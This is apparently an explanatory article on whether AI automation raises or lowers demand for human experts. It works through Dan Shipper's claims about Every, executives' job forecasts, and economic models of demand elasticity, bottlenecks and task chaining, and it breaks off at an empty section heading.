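# The "AI Paradox": Does Automation Raise Demand for Human Experts?

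## The claim that automation creates more expert work

The "AI paradox" is the claim that the more expert work a company hands to artificial intelligence (AI), the more human experts it needs. It is part of a debate about what happens to programmers, writers, lawyers, doctors and other skilled people once software can cheaply produce a passable draft, program or analysis. Someone still has to choose among the results, correct them and take responsibility for them. Some argue that this leaves skilled people with more to do than before. Others argue that one expert using AI can do the work of several, so employers need fewer experts.

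The claim took its present form in Every's *After Automation*, an essay by Dan Shipper published on 21 May 2026. Shipper is co-founder and chief executive of Every, a company of almost 30 people that writes about AI, sells software that runs on it and trains other firms to use it. He reports that Every automates everything it can, yet its staff had more to do than ever. Its engineers no longer write code by hand, and for several weeks AI had answered 95 percent of his work email.

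### Shipper's argument

The argument starts from how developers train language models, the systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude. They use work people have already finished, including code, prose, images, support tickets and product plans. Shipper calls this material the residue of human expertise, meaning the part that someone made explicit enough to record. A trained model gives anyone cheap access to that past competence.

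Many more people then use it. At Every, operations and customer-service staff now write code, marketers make video thumbnails and engineers draft articles. Shipper also points to the large number of pull requests (proposed code changes) reaching one open-source project.

All these people rely on the same few models and mostly give them ordinary instructions, so the results look alike. They also tend to fit the case at hand only roughly. Shipper discussed this step with Brandon Gell, Every's chief operating officer, in *Transcript*, a podcast conversation from the day after the essay. Gell admitted sending an engineer many code changes with no idea whether they worked. By Shipper's account, the engineer would like the idea and then redo the whole thing.

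The next step in Shipper's argument is that buyers learn to recognise generic work and soon stop valuing it. They want the report or the app that suits their own company and moment, and they attach status to whatever cheap AI tools do not produce by default. Supplying that takes an expert. Some experts build systems to handle the new volume, such as review queues, automatic tests and written rules for AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks on their own). Others attempt work that was previously out of reach. Shipper's example is Calif, a small security firm that used an Anthropic model to find a serious flaw in Apple's macOS in five days, a search that typically takes weeks or months.

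The early steps of the argument are easy to observe in any office that has adopted these tools. The step about buyers is less certain. A company commissioning an advertising campaign will probably pay for something distinctive, but plenty of work doesn't need to be distinctive, and a customer who wants a serviceable instruction manual may be content with what the model produces. Even where buyers want an expert's contribution, the total amount of expert work also depends on how long each contribution takes. Shipper doesn't estimate how much expert time a finished piece of work needs now compared with before, so it is unclear whether the total rises or falls.

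Shipper limits the claim to expert-level knowledge work, the kind that Every can see from the inside, and expressly does not argue that AI creates more work in every job. But Shipper tends to drop this limit elsewhere. In *After automation*, a later and much shorter statement of the thesis, Shipper promises "more human work than ever" without mentioning the restriction. On the podcast, Shipper tells listeners that they will be fine if they learn to use each new model for whatever they do. Shipper also believes that people will permanently stay a step ahead of the models, which is a separate and much stronger claim.

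### What Every's growth can show

Shipper's main evidence is Every itself. The company has grown from four people to almost 30 since the days of GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. Most of that growth is recent. In Platformer's *The website that created an AI clone of its editor in chief*, the journalist Casey Newton reports that Every had a staff of about 15 in mid-2025 and around 30 by spring 2026.

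The essay also gives figures for customer service at Every, whose support platform includes an agent called Fin. In one week in May 2026, Fin took part in 65 percent of 202 support conversations and closed 81, or 40 percent of the total, without a human. That left 121 for people, including about 50 that Fin had joined but not finished. Waqqas Mir, who manages customer service, now spends less time on basic tickets and more on difficult cases and the system that answers the easy ones.

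These numbers show a machine taking over a good part of a job while a person's time moves to the rest, but Shipper gives no count of hours or staff from before Fin was introduced, so they don't show that the job as a whole has grown. The essay better supports a narrower claim, that agents themselves need maintenance. At first, Every gave each employee a personal agent, but it largely dropped the idea because the agents went stale when their owners stopped maintaining them. A team of engineers now keeps the shared agents running. One automation that builds slide presentations contains 18 scripts and 24 sets of instructions, and each presentation costs $62 in AI fees.

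When Newton asked why a company that automates everything had doubled in size, Shipper granted that part of the answer is that Every is growing. AI Engineer's *AI media, productivity software, and consulting*, a company profile, gives annual recurring revenue of roughly $1.2 million in September 2025. *Every.to*, an outside digest of the company's published plans, gives a growth rate of 15 percent a month. Had that pace lasted until May 2026, revenue would have tripled while the staff doubled, so Every would have needed fewer people for each dollar of sales.

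Shipper's other remarks fit that reading. When Every had 12 or 15 people, it ran six software products and a daily newsletter, which Shipper says was possible only because a single engineer could now run an entire product. On its recruitment page, *Live in the Future With Us*, Every boasts of shipping like a firm ten times its size. By its own account, then, Every gets far more out of each person, and it hired because this let it attempt more products that customers wanted. Automation can raise demand for experts in this way, but only at a company whose sales grow faster than its output per person.

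Every is also an unusual company to generalise from. It sells advice and tools for using AI during an AI boom, so its market grows when other firms automate, whatever happens to their staff. On the podcast, Gell raised a related doubt about whether the thesis would hold in a mature business of 8,000 or 10,000 people. Hours before the essay appeared, the head of the software company ClickUp had explained on social media why it was dismissing what Gell remembered as about 22 percent of its workforce. Shipper suspected that ClickUp was not doing well, and said that struggling companies cut staff and then blame AI. He may be right, but if business conditions explain the cuts at ClickUp, they can equally explain the hiring at Every. One company's experience shows that a firm can automate heavily while hiring, but not how often this happens.

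Every has also partly automated review, which complicates the argument because it reserves that work for experts. The company used 30,000 past edits by its editor in chief, Kate Lee, to build a copy-editing agent that any employee can use. Shipper told Newton that the agent is imperfect and that copy editing still can't be fully automated, but that the arrangement is much better than having Lee do everything. Lee's judgment is now applied to more documents and takes up less of Lee's time. Whether that means more or less demand for the expert depends on whether one counts the documents or the time.

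### The opposing forecasts

Much of the case against Shipper has come from people who build and sell AI. In May 2025 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned in an interview with the news site Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent (*Behind the Curtain*, 2025). Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* that in January 2026 Amodei described AI as a "general labor substitute for humans" that would displace lower-skilled people first and then move upwards.

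Taken alone, the 2025 warning is compatible with Shipper's claim, because a law firm could stop hiring graduates and still be short of partners. The January version, in which automation reaches experts later, does conflict with his claim, as does the view that it has already reached them. Shipper quotes Ken Griffin, founder of the investment firm Citadel, who said that AI agents were automating "extraordinarily high-skilled jobs" and not middling ones. Cal Newport, a computer scientist and author, records a February 2026 forecast by Mustafa Suleyman, head of Microsoft's AI division, who predicted "human-level performance on most if not all professional tasks" within twelve to eighteen months.

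Several of these executives then softened their positions. In early May, Amodei appeared with Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase. Amodei said that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, people do the remaining 10 percent, which expands to fill their working day and makes them about ten times as productive (Fortune, 2026). He was invoking the Jevons paradox, the observation that when a resource becomes cheaper to use, total use of it can rise.

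Three weeks later, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a conference in Sydney that AI would not bring a "jobs apocalypse" (Reuters, *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'*, 2026). *We try to think out loud* (2026), published by the conference's host, CommBank, reports that Altman said OpenAI's past forecasts had been roughly right about technology but "pretty wrong" about the social and economic consequences. By June, Suleyman had also backed away from predicting job losses, according to *AI Leaders Move Away From Job Loss Narrative* (Mousicos, 2026).

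The change reached beyond the AI companies. Jim Farley, the head of Ford, predicted in 2025 that AI would replace nearly half of America's white-collar workers. Ford has since hired several hundred engineers because the output of automated tools needs checking by people with deep technical knowledge, according to 华尔街见闻's *奥特曼认错、阿莫迪改口* (2026), a Chinese financial report. This is the mechanism Shipper describes, in a company that does not sell AI. 凤凰网科技's *美国科技巨头态度突变* (2026) cites a survey by the consultancy EY-Parthenon in which the share of chief executives who expected AI investment to bring large job cuts fell from about 46 percent in January 2025 to 20 percent in May 2026. It also quotes David Autor, a labour economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who suggests that executives may have changed their tone because they noticed that the labour market was not collapsing, and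 because they realised that it is bad business to tell people your product will wreck the economy.

Warnings of job losses continued. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic dig in against each other on AI jobs apocalypse* (2026) contrasts Altman's remarks in Sydney with those of the Anthropic co-founder Chris Olah, who told a conference at the Vatican the same week that there was "a real possibility" of AI displacing human labour on a very large scale. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei called lasting job loss a decent possibility and perhaps "an intrinsic property of the technology", since AI replicates human thinking so broadly. He proposed wage insurance and, if the losses prove large and permanent, long-term income support.

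The newspaper article *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs* (Jassem, 2026) presented the three levels of disruption that Anthropic set out in September for the American job market. On 25 November, *Anthropic CEO Warns AI Could Trigger Serious Employment Crisis Within Five Years* (Puri, 2026) brought the warning about entry-level work back into the news.

Peter McCrory, Anthropic's head of economics, disagrees with Amodei, at least about the near term. Lichtenberg reports that McCrory found no relative rise in unemployment among workers whose tasks Anthropic's models often automate, and expects AI to cause no notable rise by mid-2027. McCrory does see weaker hiring of young people in those workers' occupations. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the text of a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) argues from outside the industry that no laboratory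 milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, though the jobs of the future will be radically different.

Little of this is evidence about employment. Executives who are raising money or trying to win over regulators have reasons to sound alarmed one year and reassuring the next. Altman's assessment of OpenAI's own record is a good reason to be cautious about both alarming and reassuring forecasts.

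### An older irony

The idea that automation leaves people with harder work is much older than language models. "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 paper by the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, discussed industrial control rooms and aircraft flight decks. Engineers automated processes because they considered human operators unreliable. But they could automate only what they knew how to specify, so operators were left with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody had designed as a job.

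Two of those leftover tasks were especially awkward. The operator had to watch the automatic system for faults, although people are bad at watching a process in which almost nothing happens. The operator also had to take over when the system failed, which is when the process behaves abnormally and operating it takes the most skill. But that skill fades because the machine does the daily work that used to maintain it. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need manual intervention, may require the greatest investment in operator training.

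Shipper's expert, who frames a task for the machine and judges the result, is in much the same position as Bainbridge's operator. But Bainbridge argued that the remaining work is difficult and important, and did not predict that plants would employ more operators. A control room can depend entirely on its operator and still need only one. Something else must therefore increase the number of experts, and Shipper argues that the volume of new output will.

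### Tasks, jobs and three meanings of demand

Economists approach the question by treating a job as a bundle of tasks. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, uses the example of a lawyer who reviews routine documents, works out what the client wants and tests a strategy. AI may take over only the first task. An occupation's AI exposure is the share of its tasks that AI could do or speed up, and a high share does not by itself mean that jobs will be lost. McCrory notes that every occupation in the US Labor Department's catalogue includes tasks that Anthropic's models do not handle.

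"Automation and New Tasks" (2019), by Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, gave this view its standard form. When a machine takes over a task, it displaces the labour that used to perform it. But cheaper production lets firms sell more, which raises the need for labour in the remaining tasks, and technology also creates new tasks in which people have the advantage. These two effects don't necessarily offset displacement. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that they roughly did in the United States in the four decades after 1947, but that in the three decades after 1987 displacement sped up and new tasks arrived more slowly. In these terms, Shipper is betting that higher output and new tasks will outweigh displacement, while the opposing camp expects the reverse.

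Whether AI helps or harms workers depends on which tasks they are paid to do. Cheaper AI substitutes for people whose work it replaces and complements people whose work becomes more valuable alongside it. The same drafting tool can substitute for the junior who used to write first drafts and complement the senior who approves them. A tool can also do both for one person, as the copy-editing agent does for Kate Lee.

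"Demand for experts" can mean the hours of expert work that employers buy, the number of experts they employ, or what they pay each one. Writers on both sides switch between these meanings, and so conflate the claims that there is more review work, that more experts have jobs, and that experts earn more.

Experts can spend more time on review even as total demand for their work falls. Suppose ten experts each work 40 hours a week, and together they spend 350 hours producing reports and 50 hours reviewing them. The firm then adopts AI and doubles its output. Production now takes 50 hours of expert time, while review takes 200 because there are twice as many reports and the drafts are less trustworthy. The experts would be right to say they review more than ever, but their total work has fallen from 400 hours a week to 250, which is enough for six or seven people.

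Pay depends on how scarce the necessary skill is. Autor and Thompson (2026), in *Beyond Job Displacement*, therefore ask how AI changes the value of expertise as well as how many jobs it removes. If AI takes over the easy tasks, the remaining job demands more skill and fewer people qualify for it, so their pay can rise even while their number falls. If AI takes over the hard tasks, more people can do the job, so employment can grow while pay drops. Autor (2024) offered a hopeful version of the second case, suggesting that AI could let a wider range of workers take on tasks now reserved for elite experts. Those workers would gain, but they would reduce the scarcity that supports the experts' pay.

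Shipper supports the first of the three claims best, with a detailed and believable account of colleagues sending half-right work to specialists. For the second, he gives only one company's headcount and does not say how many of the new employees are experts or what share of their time they spend on review. He gives no figures for the third claim, about pay.

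## How far output must grow before more experts are needed

Total expert work equals output multiplied by the expert time each piece takes. AI cuts the time per piece, but it also makes the work cheaper, so people buy more. In the earlier example, the firm with ten experts doubled its output, while expert time per report fell to less than a third of its old level. Output would have had to grow to 3.2 times its original level to keep all ten busy.

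How much output grows depends largely on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by one percent. A one percent price cut raises the quantity bought by half a percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by two percent at an elasticity of 2. Economists call demand elastic when this number is above 1 and inelastic when it is below 1.

### The break-even point

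Suppose an expert needs p hours to produce a piece of work and r hours to review it. AI then takes over production, and the expert's review takes r′ hours, which may be more than r because the drafts need closer checking. Expert time per piece falls to a fraction s = r′/(p + r) of its old level.

Assume for now that AI costs nothing, that experts' hourly pay stays the same, and that competition forces prices down in line with costs. The price then also falls to s times its old level. If the elasticity is e at every price, sales grow by a factor of s^(−e). Multiplying the growth in output by the fall in time per piece gives the change in total expert hours:

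s^(−e) × s = s^(1−e)

When AI saves any expert time, s is below 1, and total hours rise only if e is above 1. The economist James Bessen derives the same condition for an industry such as weaving in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs* (2019). When technology lets each worker make one percent more cloth, the percentage change in employment is the elasticity minus one.

Suppose a report used to take experts nine hours to produce and one hour to review. AI now writes the draft, and experts spend two hours reviewing it. Expert time per report falls from ten hours to two, so s is 0.2 and output must grow fivefold before the experts are as busy as they were. The table gives the results as multiples of the level before AI.

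| Elasticity | Output, if AI is free | Expert hours, if AI is free | Expert hours, if AI costs as much as one expert hour per report |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 5 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 1.5 | 11.2 | 2.24 | 1.22 |

In every row, each report takes twice as much review as before. In the top row, output has also more than doubled, so experts do more than four times as much review in total, yet fewer than half as many experts are needed.

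The last column adds a charge for AI equal to the cost of one expert hour per report. With two hours of expert review, each report now costs the equivalent of three expert hours, so the price falls only to 0.3 of its old level. Customers buy fewer reports than they would if AI were free, but each report still provides just two hours of expert work, so the break-even elasticity rises from 1 to about 1.34. A charge of this size is plausible, since Every pays $62 in AI fees for each slide presentation.

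In practice AI rarely does all of the production and none of the other work. *AI and the Two Margins of Work* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) models a product as many small tasks. A firm gives a task to AI only if computing and the human time for review and correction together cost less than having a person do the task. If AI takes 90 percent of the tasks and each still needs a tenth of the human time it did before, human hours per product fall to 19 percent of their previous level, close to the figure in the example. The rule also applies to the engineer at Every who redid a colleague's code. Giving that task to AI saved the engineer no time, so the firm had no cost saving to pass on.

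### Amodei's remaining 10 percent

Amodei's remark that the last 10 percent of a job will expand to fill the day depends on the unstated assumption that customers will buy more. If each piece of work takes a tenth of the time, customers must buy ten times as much to keep everyone fully employed. If prices also fall to a tenth, that requires a price elasticity of demand of exactly 1. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers would buy about 3.2 times as much, which is enough work for roughly a third of the people.

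Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, used the lawyer example to reply to Amodei. Once AI reviews the routine documents, the lawyer's service may get better and cheaper, and more clients may come. But lawyers with 90 percent of their work automated might instead have less to do, and firms would then need fewer of them. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, illustrates the second outcome with a factory where ten workers each make one calculator a day. If each worker becomes able to make ten and customers still want only ten in total, the factory keeps one worker.

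Gans's optimistic version also includes an improvement in quality, which the formula leaves out. A lawyer who spends the freed time on strategy may provide a better service and so attract clients even at the same price. This could make up for inelastic demand, but the improvement would have to be large. In the report example, with an elasticity of 0.5, expert hours would return to their original level only if better quality led customers to want 2.24 times as many reports at any given price.

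Amodei presented the outcome partly as a decision for employers. He said that companies can do the same with fewer resources, which leads to layoffs, or do more with the same resources, which "requires creativity" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*). A firm that wants to produce ten times as many contracts still has to find buyers for them, though creativity may help it think of a service that nobody has offered before. Neither Amodei nor Gans estimates the elasticity of demand for legal work, but Gans lists it among six things to find out before turning AI exposure into a forecast.

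### When juniors did the producing

We have assumed so far that the same experts produce and review the work. In many offices, junior staff write the drafts and a senior colleague checks them, which makes the result very different.

Suppose a report takes nine hours of junior time at $40 an hour and one hour of senior time at $100, so it costs $460. AI replaces the juniors, and the senior needs two hours to review the draft, so the cost falls to $200. At an elasticity of 0.5, customers buy about 1.5 times as many reports. Senior time therefore rises from one hour to about three for every report the firm used to sell, while total human time falls from ten hours to about three.

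Automation would triple the demand for senior work in this firm. Senior hours would double even if customers bought no more reports than before, because each review takes twice as long. Total hours, however, would recover only if the elasticity of demand were above about 1.93, and at an elasticity of 0.5 the firm's wage bill would fall by about a third.

So whether the paradox holds depends on who wrote the drafts before AI. If experts wrote their own, AI takes over most of their work, and only a large rise in sales can make up for the loss. If juniors wrote them, AI displaces the juniors, and the experts' work can grow even if sales stay flat. The engineers at Every fit neither case neatly, because they used to write the code themselves but now also receive drafts from colleagues.

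Lichtenberg describes the same split in law, where an expanding market could be good for partners but bad for first-year associates whose document review work no longer exists. In *Execution and Evaluation* (2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, separates execution (producing a first version) from evaluation (judging it). His illustration holds output fixed and assumes AI can take over at most half of the evaluation. A 10 percent fall in the human time needed for execution then cuts total human work by 7.5 percent in a job that is 60 percent execution, but by only 5.7 percent in one that is 40 percent execution. If junior jobs contain more execution, they should shrink first, which payroll data on senior and junior workers can test.

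### Coal, cloth and bank tellers

Coal is the best-known case of efficiency increasing the use of a resource. In nineteenth-century Britain, people worried that coal would run out, and engineers replied that better steam engines would need less of it. The economist William Stanley Jevons disagreed. Evans's *AI and the automation of work* retells his argument that more efficient engines would be cheaper to run, so people would build more of them, find new uses for them and burn more coal in total. In terms of the formula, coal per unit of work fell, but the amount of work people wanted from steam engines grew by more.

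Evans applies this to office work. Typewriters and carbon paper let a clerk produce more than ten times as many documents, and adding machines did something similar for bookkeeping, yet employers hired far more clerks. Accounting employment also rose after spreadsheets arrived. Evans gives no employment figures, but if the tenfold gain is right, paperwork must have grown more than tenfold.

The Jevons effect held for coal because steam engines of the time could not run without it, so more steam power required more coal. Cheap AI drafts will certainly lead people to use more drafts, but expert hours will grow with them only if each finished piece still needs an expert. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) sets two conditions for the effect to help an occupation: demand for its work must respond strongly to price, and technology must not easily replace the human part.

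Even where both conditions hold, they may not last. Bessen studied three US industries, cotton cloth, steel and cars, in which employment grew for decades alongside rapid automation and then shrank. During the nineteenth century, output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold while consumption of the cloth rose a hundredfold, which implies that the labour needed to make it more than tripled. But the number of production workers in broadwoven textiles fell from over 300,000 in 1958 to 16,000 in 2011. Trade explains part of that loss, especially since the mid-1990s.

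Bessen's explanation is that demand became less elastic. When cloth was expensive, many people owned a single set of clothes, and a lower price let them buy a second. Later they bought cloth for curtains. Eventually most people had all the cloth they wanted, and further price cuts increased sales very little. His estimates, which he calls very rough, show the same pattern in all three industries.

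| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

Demand for expert work is most likely to be elastic where many people currently go without it. Plenty of people who could use a lawyer can't afford one. But a company that needs one set of audited accounts a year probably won't order a second just because the price has halved.

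Bank tellers are the example optimists cite most often, but they are a less clear-cut one. David Oks (2026) reports in *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* that a cash-machine transaction cost a bank 27 cents, against $1.07 with a teller. As the machines spread, the average number of tellers per branch fell from 21 to about 13. Yet teller jobs grew from just under 300,000 in 1970 to about 600,000 by 2010, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The usual explanation is that branches became cheaper, so banks opened more of them, and that tellers moved from counting cash to selling loans and credit cards.

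The arithmetic supports a weaker version of this story. With 13 tellers per branch instead of 21, banks needed about 62 percent more branches to keep the number of tellers level. Oks quotes figures from David Autor for 1988 to 2004, when tellers per branch fell by more than a third and urban branches increased by more than 40 percent. Those changes roughly cancel out, which helps explain why teller jobs survived the cash machine, but not why their number doubled over four decades. Deregulation also allowed banks to open more branches in those years, so lower costs don't fully explain even the survival of teller jobs.

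Teller employment then fell, from 332,000 full-time tellers in 2010 to 164,000 in 2022 by Oks's count. Oks blames mobile banking, because cash machines had long since spread everywhere. Customers who bank on their phones have little reason to visit a branch, and the number of commercial bank branches per person has fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2009. In *Tellers*, its profile of the occupation, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics uses a broader count of 339,200 jobs in 2025 and projects a further fall of 13 percent by 2035. The bureau expects branches to keep closing, and those that remain to need fewer tellers as video kiosks let one teller serve customers in several places.

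People still wanted banking services but found a way to get them without a teller, so the elasticity of demand for banking could no longer sustain tellers' jobs. Bessen makes the same point about AI, that more demand for a product creates no demand for workers if a machine has replaced them completely. For that reason, and because markets can saturate, he expected his framework to be useful for only ten or twenty years after 2019.

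### Where the formula breaks down

A bank could pass the savings from cash machines on to customers through lower fees or keep them as profit, and a law firm has the same choice. If a firm keeps its old price, sales stay the same and expert hours in the report example fall by 80 percent, however elastic demand is. If it passes on half the saving, the break-even elasticity rises from 1 to about 3.15. Large clients can force prices down. HCAMag's *AI is threatening to disrupt this profession's pay* reports that Wall Street banks are pressing major law firms to cut their fees because of AI. This pressure hurts the firms' margins, but without lower prices there is no reason to expect the extra demand on which the paradox relies.

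A constant elasticity is also a poor description of demand after a very large price cut, because the market can saturate as the price falls. Under the exponential demand curve, one of those Bessen considers, elasticity falls in proportion to the price. If it starts at 1.5 and AI cuts the price by 80 percent, it ends at 0.3. Expert hours then fall by about a third, whereas a constant elasticity of 1.5 would have more than doubled them. For expert hours to stay the same, the elasticity would have to start at about 2. An estimate based on how customers respond to small discounts could therefore be badly misleading about AI's effect on expert hours.

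Standards may rise as well. *Judgement in the Age of Jev* (2026), which warns against treating the Jevons effect as a law, suggests that cheaper evaluation could lead an organisation to assess a proposal against twenty criteria instead of three. The paper is about machine evaluation, so the additional checks need not take any expert time. But suppose they do, and review of each report grows from two hours to six. If demand is inelastic, the longer review helps the experts. At an elasticity of 0.5, their hours fall to 77 percent of the old level instead of 45 percent. At 1.5 it hurts them, because it keeps the price up and their hours rise by only 29 percent instead of more than doubling. It doesn't hurt them if customers value the stricter checking enough to pay for it.

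The supply of experts matters too, since it takes years to train one. At an elasticity of 1.5, the firm in the example would want 2.24 times as many expert hours at the old rate of pay. If no more experts are available, competition for them raises their pay, and with it the price of a report, until demand matches the available hours. In the example, hourly pay rises by about 71 percent. Output grows fivefold but employment doesn't change, so a study that counted only jobs would miss the increase in demand for experts. If demand were inelastic, with an elasticity of 0.5, pay would instead have to fall by 80 percent to keep every expert fully employed, and many would presumably leave before it fell that far.

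A further difficulty is that a firm can cut staff faster than it can find new customers. Amodei raised the problem of speed right after invoking Jevons, saying that "AI is moving faster than all these previous technologies" and that a system under unusual strain may behave strangely. Bessen argues instead that if demand is elastic, faster progress creates jobs faster. They disagree about how quickly output can grow. In Esposito and Zhang's simulation of a whole economy, where products take time to expand, a sudden gain in AI efficiency immediately cuts the hours that firms hire by 4.6 percent. When the same gain is spread over seven years, hours dip by only about a quarter of a percent and recover after about seven years.

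Finally, growing firms may give the new work to AI. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labour market in which AI workers compete with people for jobs. Unemployment still rises by 7.2 percentage points at an elasticity of 1.5, which is well above the simple break-even point. The increase shrinks to 0.7 points at an elasticity of 4 and 0.3 points at 8. AI does about a third of the work in every case, and people keep their jobs only where firms grow enough to add AI without replacing them.

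## Why checking limits what AI can deliver

If a report takes two hours to review, an expert working 40 hours a week can approve 20 a week, whether AI drafts 20 or 2,000. Once AI drafts reports faster than the expert can review them, review becomes the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process, and faster drafting only adds to the reports waiting for review.

Many economists think bottlenecks benefit the people who work at them. Autor (2026), in the lecture slides *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, links bottlenecks directly to demand for labour. Employers want workers for what they add to output, so when a step needs people, their work becomes more valuable as the other steps produce more. Growiec (2021), in *Automation, Partial and Full*, adds the most important condition: automating some steps of a complex task raises demand for human work in the rest, but automating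 all of them lowers it.

### Output with one scarce input

The standard way to calculate the effect is a production function with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES). Let M be machine input and H human input, each equal to 1 at the start. If they have equal weights, output is

Y = (0.5 × M^ρ + 0.5 × H^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily machines and people can replace each other. It is the percentage by which a firm raises its ratio of machine to human input when people become one percent more expensive relative to machines. If σ is zero, the firm needs the two in fixed proportions, as an airline needs planes and pilots. If σ is infinite, either can do the other's work.

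Take a σ of 0.25, which is what researchers estimated for software teams (a later section covers their study). Then ρ is −3. Now let AI increase machine input tenfold while human hours stay the same:

Y = (0.5 × 0.001 + 0.5 × 1)^(−1/3) ≈ 1.26

Doubling machine work (M) adds 21 percent to output, but multiplying it by ten adds only 26 percent, so more AI hardly helps after the first doubling. Autor's slides give a formula from the economists Jones and Tonetti for the gain from automating an input without limit, (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)), where s is that input's share of costs. With s at 0.5 and σ at 0.25, the formula gives 1.26, which is also a 26 percent gain.

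Human time is now the scarce input. One more hour adds about 2.5 times as much output as before, so if the output price stays constant, that hour is worth about 2.5 times as much. The table shows the effects of the same tenfold increase in machine input at other elasticities. Its last column assumes that each input is paid according to the output its last unit adds.

| Elasticity of substitution | Output (was 1) | Value of one more human hour (was 1) | Human share of income (was 50%) |
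|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1.26 | 2.52 | 99.9% |
| 1 | 3.16 | 3.16 | 50% |
| 2 | 4.33 | 2.08 | 24% |
| Infinite | 5.50 | 1 | 9% |

In the bottom row, people are no longer a bottleneck. An hour of their work adds as much as before, but that is now a small part of a much larger total. Autor describes the same change for a whole economy in which machines can do every task. There would be plenty of work, he writes, but it wouldn't matter whether humans did it.

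The output price will probably fall as output grows, which reduces the gain to experts without necessarily removing it. If the price elasticity of demand is 0.5, selling 26 percent more requires a price cut of about 37 percent, and an extra human hour is then worth about 1.6 times its old value. In this example, the value rises as long as the price elasticity is above 0.25, the same number as σ. This condition is much easier to meet than the break-even elasticity of 1 in the previous section, where AI took over hours that experts used to work. Here AI expands only the machine's part, so the experts are in the position of the senior who used to check the juniors' drafts.

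### Freed time and the remaining tasks

The CES function represents human work as a single input. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) instead divides a job into several tasks whose qualities multiply, so one botched task can spoil the whole product. The paper builds on a 1993 theory that the economist Michael Kremer named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In the paper's model, a worker divides a fixed amount of time among the tasks, and a machine can take over any of them at a given quality.

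Imas works through a version in which the quality of a manual task is proportional to the time spent on it. With h hours and n tasks, each task gets h/n hours. When machines take over k tasks, each remaining task gets h/(n − k). Suppose a consultant has 40 hours for four tasks, and AI takes over two of them and does them as well as the consultant did. The other two now get 20 hours each instead of 10, so their quality doubles. Because output is the product of the task qualities, it quadruples. If AI did its two tasks only half as well, output would stay the same as before.

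Gans and Goldfarb call this the focus mechanism, and conclude that labour income can rise when automation is partial. They also argue that AI exposure scores overstate displacement when tasks depend on one another, because the scores count each task separately. Automating one task changes the return to automating the next, so a firm may automate nothing for years and then automate several tasks at once, even if AI improves steadily.

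The focus mechanism depends largely on how much extra time improves the work. A lawyer who spends 20 hours on a contract instead of ten will probably find more problems, but not twice as many, and eventually there are none left to find. The employer must also let the worker spend the freed time on the same product. If the firm instead asks for twice as many contracts at the old quality, the arithmetic of the previous section applies.

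The gain may also be short-lived. Imas imagines a firm that could automate one task for $10 million. The firm would still need the worker if 19 other tasks remained, but it would save the entire salary if this were the last one. The incentive to automate is strongest when only one human task remains, which is also when that task may be most valuable. Gans acknowledges that wages are hard to predict then, because the worker contributes more while the employer has a better alternative. Firms can also redraw jobs. Gans (2026) finds in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation* that this can preserve a top job while eliminating the less expert role that used to perform the automated task.

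### One check for a whole chain

An expert doesn't have to inspect every step that AI performs. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models production as a sequence of steps, all of which the firm must complete. A person can do a step manually or have AI do it and check the result. AI can also do several consecutive steps in a chain, with a person checking only the final output.

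One example is a data scientist who defines a business question, finds the data, builds an analysis, drafts a report and presents it. AI could handle the three middle steps as one chain, with the data scientist checking only the drafted report. Adding another step to the chain would then require no extra checking, but it would make the whole attempt more likely to fail.

Suppose each check takes 30 minutes, and the AI must redo any work that fails, which is then checked again. If the AI gets each step right 95 percent of the time, checking the three steps separately takes about 95 minutes on average, while checking only the report takes about 35. If it gets each step right only half the time, seven out of eight attempts at all three steps fail, so checking only the report takes four hours on average, compared with three for separate checks. More reliable AI therefore needs less review for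 each finished piece of work, which makes checking less of a bottleneck, so more AI output does not necessarily mean more reviewing.

Chaining AI steps together can also change who reviews the work. Before AI, a firm might employ several specialists and lose time whenever work passed from one to another. With a long enough chain, one person, possibly less skilled than any of them, can oversee all of it. Demirer and colleagues expect small improvements in AI to change little about how a firm organises work until a longer chain becomes worthwhile, at which point its demand for labour can shift abruptly.

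They test the chaining idea by combining a US catalogue of occupational tasks, ratings of AI exposure and Anthropic's records of how people use its models. The steps AI performs tend to be next to each other. Among occupations with the same share of exposed steps, AI performs fewer of those steps where they are scattered through the workflow. AI is also more likely to perform a step if it performs the neighbouring ones. A language model supplied the order of the steps in each occupation, so that order may not match how people actually work. The tests also don't measure whether one overseer replaces several specialists.

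Checking just the final result saves work only if that check catches mistakes from earlier steps. Sometimes it does, as when a program fails to run. But a polished report based on the wrong data can look exactly like a good one, and the data scientist might find the mistake only by redoing the search that AI was meant to spare them.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

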